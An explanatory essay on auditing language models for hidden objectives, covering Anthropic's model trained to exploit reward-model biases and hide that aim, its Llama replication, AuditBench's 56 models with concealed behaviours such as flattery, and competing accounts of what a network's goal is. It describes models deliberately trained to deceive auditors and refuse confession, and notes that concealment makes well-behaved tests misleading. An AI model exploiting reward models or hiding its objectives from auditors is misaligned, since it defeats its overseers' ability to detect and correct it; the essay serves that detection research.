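Auditing a model is harder if it has learned not to reveal what it is doing. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained such a model and challenged four teams to discover its objective. The objective was to exploit the biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses during training in place of human judges.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original team trained the model. They first used synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model act on the biases and hide its objective. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that outside reviewers can't identify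 the biases from the model's outputs alone, because the biases are fictional.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Some of the evidence available in the original model came from unusual prompts. Marks and colleagues found that 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases when the model wrote the user's next message, and 11.4% did when it continued a text about "the assistant" in the third person. Their interpretability audit used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into features. They had trained it on the synthetic documents, so even the evidence from the model's internals drew partly on the model's training data.

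Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B. Instead of using reinforcement learning, they gave the model pairs of responses and trained it to prefer the one that exploited more biases. They left five biases out of this stage, but the model also learned to exploit those more often. Finally, they trained it not to confess, after which the two sampling tricks almost never worked.

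The researchers take the result for the five untrained biases as evidence that the model internalised a general objective. Rewarding the other biases strengthened these five, so the model evidently learned something the biases have in common. Separate habits learned from the documents wouldn't explain that effect, although *AuditBench* shows that documents describing a behaviour can induce it without any demonstrations. The common element could be the aim of satisfying reward models, or a general tendency to act like the assistant in the documents.

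New documents claiming that reward models now give low scores to film recommendations could help to distinguish a model that aims at approval from one with a fixed set of habits. The first should stop recommending films, while the second should continue. Højmark and colleagues similarly varied what a model believed about its grader.

The researchers found a feature in the replica that was active wherever the model exploited a bias and when it processed the synthetic documents. They used a standard autoencoder trained without the documents or this model, so the finding depends less on knowing the training data. But the same feature responds to chemistry and machine learning in the original Llama model, and the researchers didn't report changing the feature to see whether the biased behaviour stopped. They also didn't run an auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have led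 a team to the objective.

### What later audits read

Anthropic later gave the original challenge to an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent succeeded 42% of the time. Because the agent had all three, that figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

*AuditBench* compares tools by testing each one separately. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

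| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools didn't use the target's internals and relied on a second language model to write varied texts and prompts. Tools that did use the internals helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, where they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger kind, they made the investigator slightly less successful. Steering towards honesty did harm because models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, which misled the investigator. A confession produced by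 steering is therefore poor evidence of a stored goal.

In one case, the investigator discovered a model's opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder. Features related to AI governance led the investigator to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. The investigator succeeded more often, in 15 of 16 runs, with the tool that supplied plain texts for the model to continue.

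The best tools may work largely by recovering traces of the training data. The plain-text tool was especially good with models trained on documents. Another model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and when it had to write the user's turn, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. These invented users are a good clue to what was in the training data, and they reflect information in the weights if we treat weights as a record of training, but they don't show how the model chooses its answers.

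The researchers trained the behaviours into adapters, so they also know which weight difference produces each one. That doesn't settle whether an adapter contains an objective. *AuditBench* describes one model as always flattering the user and another as one that "secretly wants user to become attached". The researchers trained both by the same methods, so the word "wants" comes from the label, not from anything found in the weights.

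Labels can also misstate a model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models, and only seven showed their stated behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than an ordinary model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that all such behaviours come from narrow fine-tuning, so nobody knows whether tools that reveal them would also reveal behaviours that arise on their own.

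### Goals as internal variables

Some researchers expect to find a network's goal as a variable that they can locate and change. The best reason to expect this is flexible success like that of Shea's squirrel, since one variable that specifies the outcome explains behaviour that would otherwise require a long list of responses. Such a variable would also support predictions. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a mesa-optimiser's behaviour should continue to serve its mesa-objective in new conditions, because the network computes the behaviour from that objective. Such networks are possible. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, which its designers built to search through a tree of possible futures.

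However, a network can behave flexibly without a separate variable for its goal. Taufeeque and colleagues describe no kernel in the Sokoban network that scores outcomes by how many boxes are on targets. The preference for targets is part of the procedure. Researchers could move a target in the activations, as Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, but they might have to change many kernels together to make the network pursue something other than targets. Weight steering also changes tendencies through many weights at once, and its success doesn't show that anyone has located a goal.

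### Goals as many tendencies

Mini and colleagues conclude that their network has several goals that depend on context. Using three distances in the maze, they predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Most tellingly, the straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps. A tendency triggered by nearby cheese would produce this pattern. An agent that valued cheese and planned its route would care about the number of steps instead, since it can't walk through walls.

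Langosco and colleagues saw something similar in a game where an agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training, chests outnumbered keys two to one. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory.

But an agent whose choices vary with context may still have a single goal. Suppose reaching the corner always scores 8, reaching cheese scores 5 and each step subtracts 1. If the corner is six steps away, going there scores 2. Cheese two steps away scores 3, so the agent takes it, but cheese four steps away scores only 1, so the agent heads for the corner. The straight-line effect is harder to explain this way, though a single objective combined with a poor estimate of walking distance could produce it.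 Anyone who explains the behaviour by tendencies must also specify in advance which contexts trigger which tendency, because otherwise the explanation could fit any behaviour.

### Goals as an observer's description

On a third view, a system has a goal if describing it that way predicts its behaviour well. Langosco and colleagues use a formal version of this idea. They compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. The "agent" explanation assumes that the system pursues some reward function, and the "device" explanation assumes that it follows some fixed rule for what to do in each situation. Each explanation averages over many candidates:

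p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) p(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) p(d)

Here R is a possible reward function, d is a possible rule, and p(R) and p(d) are their probabilities before anyone sees the path. The system counts as goal-directed if p_agent is larger. In a small grid world, one policy reliably went to where the goal had been in training. The negative logarithm of the probability, which is lower for a better explanation, was 14.1 for the agent explanation and 30 for the device explanation. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck elsewhere, it was 72 for the agent explanation and 69 for the device explanation, so the device explanation was better.

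One advantage of this view is that it can be tested without looking inside the network. It also explains why "heads for the right-hand end" is a useful description of the CoinRun agent, while ascribing an objective to a bottle cap is not useful. But several descriptions can fit the same behaviour until conditions change. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach yellow diagonal lines, so "seeks lines" and "seeks yellow things" predicted its behaviour equally well. When they then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

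Concealment makes the difficulty worse, because if a model behaves well whenever someone tests it, the goal that best describes its observed behaviour will be harmless, even if the weights would produce harmful behaviour elsewhere. The formal comparison also depends on which goals the observer considers and how likely each seems beforehand. Langosco and colleagues concede that useful prior probabilities are hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

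The observer's view is enough to account for the CoinRun results. The tendencies view fits the maze network better because it accounts for the straight-line effect and the several mechanisms that track the cheese. The internal-variable view is right that such a network can contain a variable that redirects it, but the variable found so far represents the cheese's location rather than an objective.

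### Restating a claim about a goal

Consider the sentence "The replicated Llama model has the goal of pleasing reward models." With the evidence named, it becomes:

This model trained on documents about 52 reward-model biases and on pairs of responses that favoured 46 of them. The training made it more likely to do what the documents say reward models prefer, including for five biases that the pairs left out. The resulting change in weights causes this behaviour, and one feature in the activations accompanies it.

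The restated version describes the training, weights, activations and behaviour separately, and each part can be checked. On the internal-variable view, the word "goal" would add the claim that the model consults a representation of what reward models prefer when it chooses an answer. To support that stronger claim, researchers would have to find such a representation and replace one preference in it with another, such as a preference for long answers with one for short answers. The model's answers should then become shorter across many topics, including ones the researchers hadn't used to find the representation. Removing the representation should also make the model exploit the biases less without damaging its other abilities.
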